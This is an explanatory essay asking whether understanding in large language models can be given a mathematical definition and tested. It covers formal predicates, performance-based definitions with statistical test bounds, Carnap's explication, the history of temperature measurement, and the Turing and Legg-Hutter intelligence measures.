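# Whether understanding can be defined mathematically and tested for in learned functions

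## What the question asks

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They translate, write computer code and pass examinations, and people disagree about whether they understand any of it. Part of the trouble is that "understanding" has no rigorous definition that everyone accepts, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models*. One response is to define understanding mathematically, in terms of what a trained model computes, and then check which models have it. Some who favour this add that nobody should claim that models do or don't understand until such a definition exists. Judging that proposal takes some vocabulary, mostly from machine learning, with a little from philosophy.

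### Learned functions

A function assigns one output to each input. Suppose someone wants to predict people's weight from their height with a straight line, y = ax + b. Each choice of a and b gives a different line, and together these lines form a function class, the set of functions under consideration. Training means adjusting a and b until the line runs close to the measurements. The final line is the learned function.

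Neural networks work the same way, with far more numbers to adjust. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, writes the learned function as f_θ: X → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs, Y is the set of possible outputs, and θ stands for all the adjustable numbers, called parameters. The network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by some parameters, adds others, and applies a simple fixed operation, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In Freeborn's example of a network that recognises cats, the input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, given as a list of 784 numbers, and the output is a probability for each of the labels "cat" and "not a cat". Researchers train the network on one set of examples and keep back another, the test data, to check whether the function also gives the right outputs for new inputs.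 The function generalises if it does, and has memorised the training examples if it succeeds only on those.

A language model's function takes text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Keller and Eisenmann's example is "unhappiness", which becomes "un", "h" and "appiness"). The function then returns a probability for every token that could come next. With V for the vocabulary of tokens, V* for the sequences one can build from it, and Δ(V) for the probability distributions over V, this is

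f_θ: V* → Δ(V).

Given "The best pet is a", the function might return 0.4 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and small values for everything else. To produce the text that a user reads, a program then picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and calls the function again. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) insists on distinguishing the learned distribution from samples drawn from it, such as a single odd answer. The parameters stay fixed once training ends, so ordinary use does not change f_θ.

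It also matters which parts of a system count as the function. Companies wrap the model in code that assembles the prompt, calls outside tools and feeds the results back in. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. Lin cites a genomics system that scored 0.83 on a benchmark when it had access to scientific databases, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The model alone and the model with its databases compute different functions, so whether one understands genomics doesn't settle whether the other does.

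### The question as a predicate

The statement "f understands target T" can be written as a predicate U(f, T), which is either true or false for any given f and T. The formal question is whether anyone can define U exactly enough to decide, for each f in a given set F, whether U(f, T) is true.

The target, T, cannot be left out. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, observe that people always understand something in particular, such as arithmetic, magnetism or Buddhism. Even "arithmetic" is too loose, since a tenth-grader and a prize-winning mathematician face different standards. So even with a definition of U, someone would still have to specify T.

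"Exactly enough to decide" also combines two requirements, that a property be defined exactly and that there be a way to check for it. An exact property can still be impossible to check in general. For example, whether a computer program will ever stop running is a precise question, yet no general procedure answers it for all programs. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition, which is based on how well a system answers a specified set of questions, has a milder version of this problem. The definition is exact, but they concede that certainty would require asking every question in the set, which is often infinite. They settle for high confidence from a random sample.

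Freeborn, like many philosophers, treats understanding as a matter of degree. A true-or-false predicate for understanding therefore needs a cut-off, and someone has to defend where it falls. Such a definition can still be useful, as pass marks are, but its cut-off may have to be chosen on non-mathematical grounds.

F, "a set of learned functions", can be read in three ways, and an argument that works for one reading may fail for another.

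On the simplest reading of the question, F contains many trained models, each a single function, and U separates those that understand from those that don't. Benchmark tables suggest this reading, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition fits it because the definition applies to any question-answering system.

A single model is also a set of functions, because a network feeds the output of one small function into the next. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for understanding among these parts. They point to "features", internal patterns that respond to the same thing under different descriptions, and to "circuits", compact pieces of computation that replace many memorised cases. They want to know which parts perform a given task. A model could handle one task by rote and another in a way that might count as understanding,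 and a single verdict on the whole model would hide this difference. Researchers use this sense of "function" when they study how models compute internally.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, use the word "function" in another sense, to mean an interpretation of one concept. Let X be all the strings relevant to the concept of a haiku. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0,1} that marks each string as valid or invalid, and exactly one of these functions, f*, is correct. Understanding the concept means having f = f*. Someone who thinks haikus run 5-8-5 syllables has an interpretation that differs from f* in a predictable way. Here F holds the possible interpretations of a concept, with one set for humans and another for language models. The difference between these sets matters when people give language models tests written for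 humans.

### Behaviour, mechanism and evidence

Two programs can compute the same function in different ways. To sum the whole numbers from 1 to n, one program adds them one at a time, while another calculates n(n + 1)/2. Both return 5050 for n = 100, and they agree for every other n. They have the same input-output behaviour, meaning which output goes with which input, but different mechanisms, meaning the internal steps that produce the output. Keller and Eisenmann draw on a similar distinction by the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses and from the physical material that runs the procedure.

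In mathematics, a function is only the pairing of inputs with outputs. Strictly, then, a predicate on functions such as U(f, T) must have the same value for both adding programs. If understanding depends on how a system reaches its answers, the predicate needs inputs beyond f, such as the parameters or the program itself.

The other distinction comes from philosophy. A property is constitutive of being a certain thing if having it is what makes something that thing, and evidential if it is only a sign. Having 79 protons in each atom's nucleus is constitutive of being gold. Being yellow and heavy is only evidence, because other metals can be yellow and heavy too. A high score on a test of understanding could be constitutive of understanding or only evidence of it, and people often do not say which they mean.

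What a test score shows about understanding depends on how understanding is defined, and people disagreed about this before ChatGPT. Winograd schemas are pairs of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to, as in "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was full" and the same sentence ending in "empty". The winning program in a 2016 competition got 58% right, little better than guessing. A few years later, Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* reported that language models had reached about 97% on one such set, roughly the human level, but denied that they understood, because models could exploit statistical shortcuts such as the association of sports cars with speed. This argument treats the score as evidence that other facts can outweigh. Someone who identifies understanding with performance could accept the same facts and say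 that the test covered too narrow a range of performance. The dispute continues. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which found that models with strong benchmark records struggled on tasks in constructed languages, concludes that comparing outputs with answer keys or human scores is not enough.

### Falling bodies

*Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, illustrates this with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of observations and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds, it gives 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, so LOOK-UP can do better on a test that uses only times in its table. In the example, LOOK-UP answers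 83% correctly and EQUATION 76%.

Dr Benchmark says LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects, because performance is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode says EQUATION does, because its inner structure captures something about how distance depends on time that the table leaves implicit, and a test score is only indirect evidence of such structure. The percentages are invented, and their exact size doesn't matter. The two scientists agree on every fact about the systems but disagree about what the tests measure, so more testing of the same kind would not bring them together.

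Chen and colleagues sort the possible positions into two core accounts. On a model-based account, understanding depends on what is inside a system, such as a representation that preserves the structure of the target. This favours EQUATION, which explicitly represents how distance depends on time. The account needs a list of the internal properties that count and a reliable way of finding them. It also has to deal with structure that a system has but doesn't use. We would hardly say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if their brain somehow encoded it but they kept misapplying it.

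On an ability-based account, understanding consists in performance or patterns of behaviour, whatever produces them. Such an account need not favour LOOK-UP. When asked about 2.37 seconds, a time missing from the table, EQUATION gives a sensible answer while LOOK-UP fails. If the relevant ability includes handling new cases, Dr Benchmark has reason to favour EQUATION instead, without examining how either system works. The difficulty is then how to infer a general ability from the answers observed so far. Success with objects in a vacuum, for example, might show understanding of falling objects in general, or only of objects in a vacuum.

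Either account can include two further requirements, one of which concerns causal history. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has come to know a patient, Alex, over many conversations. Conversations with another person, Alex B., whom the system has never met, would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Some people will want to say that it understands Alex but not Alex B. If they are right, U(f, T) has the wrong form, because the function and its parameters would be the same whichever of the two the system had met. The definition would also have to mention the system's past.

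The other requirement concerns subjective experience, as when a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not yet know what love is. This requirement does not readily distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION, and Chen and colleagues suspect that, at least for some targets, experience is more plausibly a cause of understanding than what understanding consists in. The requirement is still one way to explain the appeal of John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces suitable Chinese replies by following a rulebook. Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by look-up table raises a doubt closer to Dr Decode's.

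Chen and colleagues do not choose among these accounts, and they allow that "understand" may have several legitimate senses. They ask only that anyone who says a system understands something name the system, the target and the account, and say whether the evidence constitutes understanding or only indicates it.

### Whose understanding

The word "understanding" also covers what people understand about models, which is easy to confuse with what models themselves understand. Engineers can write down every parameter of a network and every multiplication it performs and still be unable to say why it gives the answers it does, which Keller and Eisenmann describe as the black-box problem. This gap in human understanding tells us little about whether the model understands arithmetic. *What Does It Mean to Understand?* (Ierusalem and Senin, 2019), a short note laid out like Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*,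 offers a criterion only for human understanding. Under this criterion, we understand neural networks when, told that the best model for some task has 100 layers, we can reply that 101 would be better. A network's makers could pass or fail this test whether or not the network met a given definition of U. The two kinds of understanding are still connected in practice, because anyone who holds a model-based account has to understand a model's workings fairly well before saying what it understands.

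### Define, test, or be silent

The proposal makes three claims about a model's understanding. The first is that nobody can check whether a learned function understands a target until "understands" has a mathematical definition. The second is that, with a definition, people can examine actual models and find out which ones satisfy it. The third is that, without a definition, nobody should assert that a model does or does not understand, an instruction that relies on the authority of the closing sentence of the *Tractatus*. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, they might think testing requires a definition but see no reason to keep quiet until there is one, or they might accept a definition as exact but doubt that any feasible test would show whether a model meets it.

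## The case for defining understanding before testing for it

People usually make the case for defining understanding first in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. To test whether models understand is to sort them into those that pass and those that fail.
2. Sorting needs a criterion, a rule for which results count as a pass.
3. If the criterion is vague, or nobody has stated it, each side of the dispute can keep its verdict whatever the results.
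4. A test that leaves every verdict standing settles nothing.
5. So the criterion has to be exact, and it has to come before the test.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about vague criteria, and there is decent evidence for that claim. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) describe a test of reasoning about arguments given to BERT, an early language model. One item argues that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The model has to choose which statement fits the argument, that grand theft auto is a felony or that it isn't. BERT came close to human performance. Then a research group noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the dataset to remove such cues, BERT did about as well as random guessing.

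People who think language models understand can treat this result as specific to BERT, while those who disagree can generalise it to other models. Mitchell and Krakauer allow that any test might contain correlations too complex for people to notice, which would let a large enough model score almost perfectly without humanlike understanding. On that view, no score could show that a model understands. But they also ask whether it would still make sense to call the correlations "spurious" if they produced abilities equivalent to human understanding, and that question seems hard to answer without a criterion for understanding.

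In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed. Two respondents who expected the same of future models could have given different answers because one had a stricter idea of "non-trivial", so we can't tell from the survey how much of the disagreement was about models and how much was about the meaning of "non-trivial".

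The BERT case also shows where the argument goes too far. People could tell, without a definition of understanding, that a model choosing answers by the word "not" doesn't understand the argument it is given. Vague concepts have clear cases, and a test can settle those, so the argument supports an exact criterion only for disputed cases. An exact criterion also doesn't have to be mathematical, since the rules of chess are exact and people write them in ordinary English. Anyone who wants a mathematical definition needs a further reason, such as wanting to prove something about every possible model.

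### Who has asked for a definition

An early source is *Understanding* (1980), a note of about a page by John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. McCarthy calls understanding a key mental quality that is difficult to formalise. He first sets aside an easy sense of the word, in which an operating system "understands" the command "logout" because it recognises the word and uses it for a single purpose. He is interested in the sense used in "He understands the epsilon-delta definition of continuous function".

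That definition says that a function f is continuous at a point a if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that f(x) is within ε of f(a) whenever x is within δ of a. A student could memorise this and still be unable to work out that δ = ε/3 is small enough when f(x) = 3x. McCarthy likes the example because repeating the definition is much easier than understanding it by a mathematics instructor's standards.

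He does not say that a definition of understanding must come before any test, though. He proposes experiments in teaching such ideas, to identify the states between repeating and understanding. He also points out that someone who doesn't understand cars, or hasn't even heard of carburettors, can tell whether another person understands cars. He suggests studying whether people can spot an incoherent repair story, such as one about reinflating the left front carburettor. None of this work requires a definition, so the note is weak support for defining understanding first.

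Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that people trying to build generally intelligent machines need a more precise definition of intelligence before they can reliably measure progress. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) says that a serious discussion of whether language models understand must start with what "understanding" means, though it expresses doubt that the word stands for a single thing. Leyton-Brown and Shoham likewise blame the deadlock in this debate on the lack of a clear definition. *On General Language Understanding* (2023) makes the weaker claim that experiments are empty unless theory guides them. Theory can guide experiments without supplying an exact definition.

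The mathematician Misha Gromov sets a much stricter standard in *Learning and Understanding in the Mirror of Mathematics, Chapters 1 and 2* (2018). He holds that we understand an idea only by recreating it mathematically, and he applies this to understanding itself. He hopes to find simple mathematics in the rules by which a mind learns. He doesn't expect a simple formula for the finished skill, because even answering questions in English takes something like a large dictionary and a grammar. If he succeeded, the result might explain how understanding arises without providing a criterion for who has it. He also notes that the physicist Roger Penrose thinks human understanding of mathematics can't be formalised at all.

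### What earlier formalisations kept and left out

Defining a concept before testing for it has worked at least once, in the theory of computation. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given statement of formal logic is valid. Someone could show that such a procedure existed by producing it, but proving that none existed meant ruling out every procedure, including those nobody had thought of, and that required an exact definition of a procedure.

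Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each defined what counts as a procedure in 1936. Turing started from a person calculating on paper and reduced the work to the steps of a machine that reads one symbol at a time from a tape and follows a finite table of rules about what to write, where to move and which state to enter next. Church's definition looked different, but Turing showed that the two cover the same functions. Both men proved that no such procedure does what Hilbert and Ackermann wanted.

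Their definitions kept the idea of following finite rules without any ingenuity. They left out time, the supply of paper and what the symbols mean, so a calculation that would outlast the universe still counts as computable. Nobody can strictly prove that the definitions capture the original idea, because that idea is informal. People accept them largely because such different definitions turned out to be equivalent.

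Church and Turing's work is a good precedent for only some claims about understanding. They needed a definition of a procedure to prove that no procedure could solve certain problems, but people had recognised procedures for long division for centuries without one. The claim that no model trained only on text could ever understand language covers every possible model, so it probably needs a definition of understanding, while the claim that a particular model understands long division may not.

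Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication is a warning about what a formalisation can leave out. On his measure, an event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, and the average over the possible messages is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

In Shannon's theory, the less surprising an event is, the less information it carries. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives the example of this morning's sunrise, which is not news. A fair coin gives 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives about 0.47 on average. Shannon kept the link between information and uncertainty, which engineers needed to work out how much a telephone line could carry, but he deliberately left out meaning. Random letters carry more information, in his sense, than an English sentence of the same length, because English is more predictable. Engineers could do without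 meaning, but people who ask whether a language model understands are often asking about meaning.

The closest precedent is intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions by experts and drew out a common idea, roughly the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version, an agent π exchanges signals with an environment μ and collects rewards. Its intelligence is

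Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π.

Here V_μ^π is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, which is at most 1. E contains every such environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 10.

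Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

The formula keeps generality as part of intelligence. If someone had changed the rules of chess, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would have been useless without human help, but Kasparov would still have been formidable. The formula leaves out how the agent works, which Legg and Hutter say they don't care about, and how much computation the agent uses. They point out that if a rat had human abilities, its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent than a human.

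The formula is seriously limited in practice because no program can calculate K in every case. Finding the shortest program that produces something requires knowing which shorter programs eventually stop. Legg and Veness call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and had to approximate it to get a test that anyone could run. A related proposal, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, uses a computable substitute for K to grade puzzles such as "a, d, g, j, ?", where the answer is m. In 2007 Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had yielded a usable test.

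Defining intelligence exactly didn't bring agreement either. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Still, this is a better argument than one about whether a machine is "really" intelligent, because it concerns an identifiable part of a formula, the weights given to the environments. It seems realistic to hope that a definition of understanding would also shift the dispute from whether a machine understands to how understanding should be defined, where people could at least see what they disagreed about.

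### Carnap's conditions and Strawson's objection

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement "explication," which he described in 1950 as turning an inexact, prescientific concept into an exact one (quoted in De Benedetto 2023). The old concept can't be exact, but informal explanations and examples should first make it as clear as possible.

Carnap set four conditions on the new concept. Pinder (2018) illustrates them in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* with Carnap's example of replacing "warmer" with "temperature".

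- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. What feels warmer usually has a higher temperature.
- Exactness: explicit rules govern its use. For temperature, the rules refer to thermometers.
- Fruitfulness: it appears in many general laws, such as the gas laws.
- Simplicity: the rules and the laws are as simple as the other conditions allow.

These conditions can conflict, and Carnap was willing to accept less similarity when they did. Biologists stopped counting whales as fish because a different classification was more useful to them. We could likewise accept a definition of understanding that contradicts some everyday judgements if it were useful, for example for predicting which models will perform well on unfamiliar problems.

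Carnap required less than the define-first argument does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he thought a concept needs explication only when it is too inexact for the purpose at hand. He treated exactness as a matter of degree and allowed several explications of one concept to coexist for different purposes, none of them the correct one. Brun (2015) argues that even calling explications definitions is a confusion. So Carnap gives people a reason to offer exact substitutes for understanding, but not to expect that one of them will settle what understanding is.

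The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that to replace an everyday concept with a scientific one is to "change the subject", not to solve a philosophical problem about the concept. He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Pinder illustrates this with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Is the plate really warm, really cold, or neither? A thermometer gives its temperature, but this doesn't explain why it seemed that neither could be wrong about its warmth.

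Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs thin slices uses a microtome, and nobody accuses him of dodging the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Carnap also thought that many philosophical puzzles come from the imprecision of ordinary language and disappear once people state them more exactly. Patrick Maher defends explication but thinks the analogy fails, because the bacteriologist isn't trying to learn how a pocketknife works, while Strawson's philosopher is trying to learn how ordinary language works.

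Who is right depends on what the person asking wants to know. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a model for unusual cases has a problem like the bacteriologist's, and an exact substitute for "understands" could serve it well. Someone who wonders whether the model understands illness as a doctor does is asking about the everyday concept. A proof that the model satisfies the substitute would help them only if they also had reason to think the two concepts agree in this case. Maher thinks good agreement in other cases can be such a reason. But this is an argument by analogy, and a sceptic can reject it while accepting the proof.

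### Temperature before its definition

The history of temperature, told in Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004), is the strongest counterexample to the claim that a definition must come before a test. People first judged hot and cold by touch. They then built instruments in which air or liquid expanded when warmed, and trusted them because they mostly agreed with touch. Later they trusted the instruments over touch when the two disagreed, as when the same water feels warm to one hand and cool to the other.

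Putting numbers on the scale was harder. Thermometer makers marked the points at which water freezes and boils, then divided the space between them into equal degrees. This assumes that the liquid expands evenly as temperature rises, which nobody could check without a thermometer they already trusted. Thermometers filled with different liquids agreed at the marked points but disagreed in between.

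In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers without a definition of temperature, requiring only that those of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures, where their readings depended on the kind of glass, while air thermometers did much better. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a theoretical definition of absolute temperature in 1848 and revised it in the following years. Physicists needed gas thermometers to apply the theory, and they used the theory to correct those thermometers. Measurement came before definition, and each helped improve the other. Even Carnap's leading example of explication fits this pattern, since his exact rules for "temperature" refer to thermometers, which people had to build first.

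A defender of the define-first argument could point out that Regnault had an exact criterion before he started, which was agreement between instruments of the same type. But this was a criterion for good thermometers and did not define temperature. The argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion, that people should say before a test which results would count for or against a claim. They can do this while the concept is still vague.

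It is less clear whether understanding can follow the same path. Early thermometer makers could build on broad agreement about hot and cold. People agree about many cases of human understanding, but Chen and colleagues' two imaginary scientists couldn't agree whether a table or an equation had more of it. Mitchell and Krakauer write that psychological tests that are reliable proxies for understanding in humans may not be reliable in language models. Different tests of understanding might converge, as air thermometers did, or they might keep diverging, which would suggest that they measure several things.

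### Turing's game

In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing accepted that testing needs a criterion, but supplied one without defining thought. He considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss, and thought it absurd to answer it by surveying how people use the words. He replaced the question with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

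Legg and Hutter list the problems with Turing's game as a test of intelligence. A machine must hide its strengths, for example by pretending to be slow at arithmetic, so it could be intelligent and still fail. The result also depends on who is judging. In one contest a judge mistook a human for a machine, saying that no human being would know that much about Shakespeare. An explicit procedure can therefore leave a good deal vague, since judges in Turing's game rely on their own idea of what is human. Strawson's complaint also applies, because someone can accept that a machine wins the game and still ask whether it thinks.

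### What a definition would have to do

A definition of understanding that could settle disputed cases must specify what a look-up table lacks. Ned Block described a machine that could pass Turing's test by looking up every answer. Legg and Hutter report that David Dowe proposed ruling out such machines by having the test also require a compressed representation of the subject. Queloz and Beckmann similarly note that students can get perfect marks through rote memorisation, and McCarthy makes the same point with his epsilon-delta example.

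Gromov's rough numbers suggest why we seldom worry that people are using a lookup table for everyday language. He estimates that there are at least 10¹⁰⁰ meaningful strings of 100 words, while the memory of a mental system holds at most about 10¹⁵ bits, so nobody can be looking the sentences up. A machine that handles only a narrow subject might be using such a table. Legg and Hutter would require only performance, and they could say that the table lacks only the answers to questions its makers left out.

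The definition should also allow for degrees of understanding, as Freeborn does, and for occasional mistakes. McCarthy expected intermediate states of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann compare Tycho Brahe, who recorded where the planets were, with Johannes Kepler, who found the pattern in their orbits, and Isaac Newton, who found laws that also covered moons and comets. Each understood planetary motion more deeply than the one before. Leyton-Brown and Shoham observe that we credit people with understanding despite the occasional bizarre mistake, so a definition that demanded perfection would exclude everyone. Queloz and Beckmann add that the kind of mistake matters, because the errors of someone who understands tend to follow a pattern that reflects the limits of their assumptions, while someone who doesn't understand fails erratically.

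A definition of understanding must not be so easy to satisfy that nearly everything qualifies. McCarthy's operating system is one example. Another comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's slogan that comprehension is compression. Taken literally, this means that a program understands a novel when it turns the text into a .zip file. Queloz and Beckmann reply that such a program picks up real patterns in how letters repeat, but not in what the novel is about. Similarly, a stenographer could shorten Brahe's records by abbreviating common terms without learning anything about planets, whereas Kepler shortened them by finding regularities in how planets move. A definition based on compression therefore has to specify which patterns a system must exploit.

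Finally, people have to be able to check whether a system satisfies the definition. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that could be used as a practical test, but their formula is uncomputable. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) separates what understanding is from how we might reliably determine that a model has it. Dowe's remedy for the look-up table shows how hard it is to satisfy all of these conditions together. Requiring the shortest possible representation of a subject would make the test uncomputable too. A tester could instead require the system to be much smaller than the table, which is easy to check, but a zipped copy of the table might pass.

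## Definitions by performance

One response to the problem of look-up tables is to stop excluding them. Leyton-Brown and Shoham define understanding purely by how well a system answers questions, whatever happens inside it. Their definition is much easier to check than one that depends on a system's inner workings. They knew of no earlier rigorous theory of understanding that anyone could apply to language models.

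### A passing grade and a ceiling on ridiculous answers

The definition starts from a domain, which has four parts, (Q, Δ_Q, A, S).

- Q is a set of questions, the scope.
- Δ_Q is a probability distribution over Q, which fixes how likely each question is to come up.
- A is a set of possible answers, one of which is "I don't know".
- S gives each answer to each question a score from 0 to 1.

For arithmetic, a program could generate questions by drawing two numbers between 0 and 1,000,000 and one of the four basic operations. An answer that scores 0 is called "ridiculous". "I don't know" can have any score, depending on the question. It might score 0 when the question is 1 + 1, but it deserves a high score when the question is whether P = NP, an unsolved problem in computer science.

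Someone then chooses a passing grade, PG, and a ceiling on the probability of a ridiculous answer, RID. A question-answering system, ans: Q → A, understands the scope if and only if

E[S(q, ans(q))] ≥ PG and P[S(q, ans(q)) = 0] ≤ RID,

where q is a question drawn at random from Δ_Q. In words, its average score must reach the passing grade, and it must almost never say anything ridiculous. A history student who averages 90% but places the Second World War in the Middle Ages once in every fifty answers would fail.

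Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 0.7 as a passing grade. They derive RID by choosing how many questions a system should be able to answer, with a given probability, without giving a ridiculous answer. For 100 questions and a probability of 95%, (1 − RID)¹⁰⁰ = 0.95. They give the solution as 0.00052, although it rounds to 0.00051. Either value allows about one ridiculous answer in 1,900. They don't set RID to zero, partly because no finite number of questions could distinguish a system that never gives ridiculous answers from one that almost never does.

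### Why they call it a definition

Leyton-Brown and Shoham claim that understanding consists in performing well, which is stronger than treating an exam result as evidence of understanding, as most people would. They rely on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who argued in 1878 that our conception of a thing's practical effects is our whole conception of the thing, so two concepts with the same practical consequences are the same concept. They conclude that once a system answers well, we learn nothing more about whether it understands by examining its internal state.

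Peirce's principle covers every conceivable practical effect, but the definition counts only answers to questions in Q, weighted by Δ_Q. Two systems could do equally well on those questions and differently on others, which is a practical difference. A pragmatist could therefore accept Peirce's principle and still find this definition too narrow. Leyton-Brown and Shoham partly agree. They grant that a dog can show it understands a command by obeying it, and that a friend can show they understand someone's sorrow with a look or an embrace. They consider only question answering because it is closest to what people dispute about language models.

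### How many questions are enough

To test a system, Leyton-Brown and Shoham draw n questions independently from Δ_Q and record the average score, ŝ, and the fraction of ridiculous answers, r̂. The true values could be somewhat higher or lower, so they calculate bounds using

d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)),

which measures how badly an observed rate x fits a true rate y. The upper bound U(x, n, δ) is the largest y for which d(x, y) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n, and the lower bound L(x, n, δ) is the smallest. Here δ is the risk of a wrong verdict that the tester will accept.

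The system passes if L(ŝ, n, δ) ≥ PG and U(r̂, n, δ) ≤ RID. It fails if U(ŝ, n, δ/2) < PG or L(r̂, n, δ/2) > RID, with δ halved because either result alone is enough to fail it. Otherwise, the tester draws no conclusion and needs more questions. They prove that a verdict reached this way is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the questions are independent, but nothing about how many questions the scope contains.

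The case of a system that gives no ridiculous answers at all is simple enough to derive directly. If its true rate of ridiculous answers is r, the chance of n answers in a row without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves this chance at δ or more satisfies (1 − r)ⁿ = δ, so the upper bound is

r = 1 − δ^(1/n).

The system passes only if this is no more than RID, so n must be at least ln δ / ln(1 − RID). With δ = 0.05 and RID = 0.00052, that is about 5,760 questions, or about 5,840 with the unrounded value of RID.

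A few ridiculous answers make the test much longer. Three in 10,000 put the upper bound at 0.00094, which is too high, though three in 100,000 would be fine. Checking the passing grade takes far fewer questions. An average of 0.9 on only 100 questions puts the lower bound at 0.81, well above 0.7.

A language model can answer thousands of questions, more than any school exam has, but grading the answers is expensive. Leyton-Brown and Shoham estimate that human grading costs $5 to $50 an answer. At $10 each, 10,000 answers would cost $100,000 to grade, and the tester would have to pay again whenever the developer retrained the model.

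### What an explanation is worth

Explanations can shorten the test. Suppose half the questions in a scope are about multiplication and half are about literature, and the system provides its procedure for multiplying. If the procedure is correct, the tester can give the system full credit for multiplication and ask only about literature. Because literature is only half the scope, a ridiculous-answer rate of up to 0.00104 on it is acceptable, and about 2,880 flawless answers are enough instead of 5,760. The saving is greater for the average score, because doubling the precision of that estimate normally takes about four times as many questions.

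An explanation has to be an unambiguous procedure, such as code, an equation or a reference to a definite source, because a plausible paragraph may be worthless. In November 2023 Leyton-Brown and Shoham told ChatGPT that event B happened during event A, and that C started after A did and ended before B did. They asked whether B or C started first. The information doesn't settle this, but ChatGPT chose B, explaining that C must have started later because it ended earlier.

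The calculation also assumes that the system used the procedure it gave, and that it would apply the procedure reliably to every question the procedure covers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham admit that the second assumption is the more optimistic, and it looks doubtful for language models. Reid and Vempala (2024), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, found that OpenAI's models at the time were better at writing code for an algorithm than at working through the algorithm on particular numbers. Mancoridis and colleagues describe a similar kind of failure. Their "potemkins" are questions about a concept that a model gets wrong after answering the key ones correctly. Having a computer run the model's code would make the second assumption much safer, but the system that passes would then be the model together with its tools.

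### Who chooses the scores and the questions

The mathematics begins only after someone has supplied S, Q and Δ_Q, and these choices can decide the verdict.

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave 127 × 82 as 10,314, when the answer is 10,414. This could count as a ridiculous answer or as an ordinary one-digit slip. If S marks answers only as right (1) or wrong (0), every wrong answer is ridiculous. The average score is then 1 minus the rate of ridiculous answers, so any system that stays under the ceiling on that rate averages at least 0.99948 and automatically meets a passing grade of 0.7. The passing grade adds a requirement only if S gives partial credit, and then someone has to decide which wrong answers deserve none.

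Mistakes in the answer key also matter more than usual when the ceiling is so low. A perfect system would fail if the key wrongly gave 0 to one correct answer in 1,000 questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from fifteen popular benchmarks. In one question, someone had 14 bags of cookies and the model had to say how many bags they had. The official answer was 2. Faults like this caused more than half of the models' apparent failures on most of the benchmarks.

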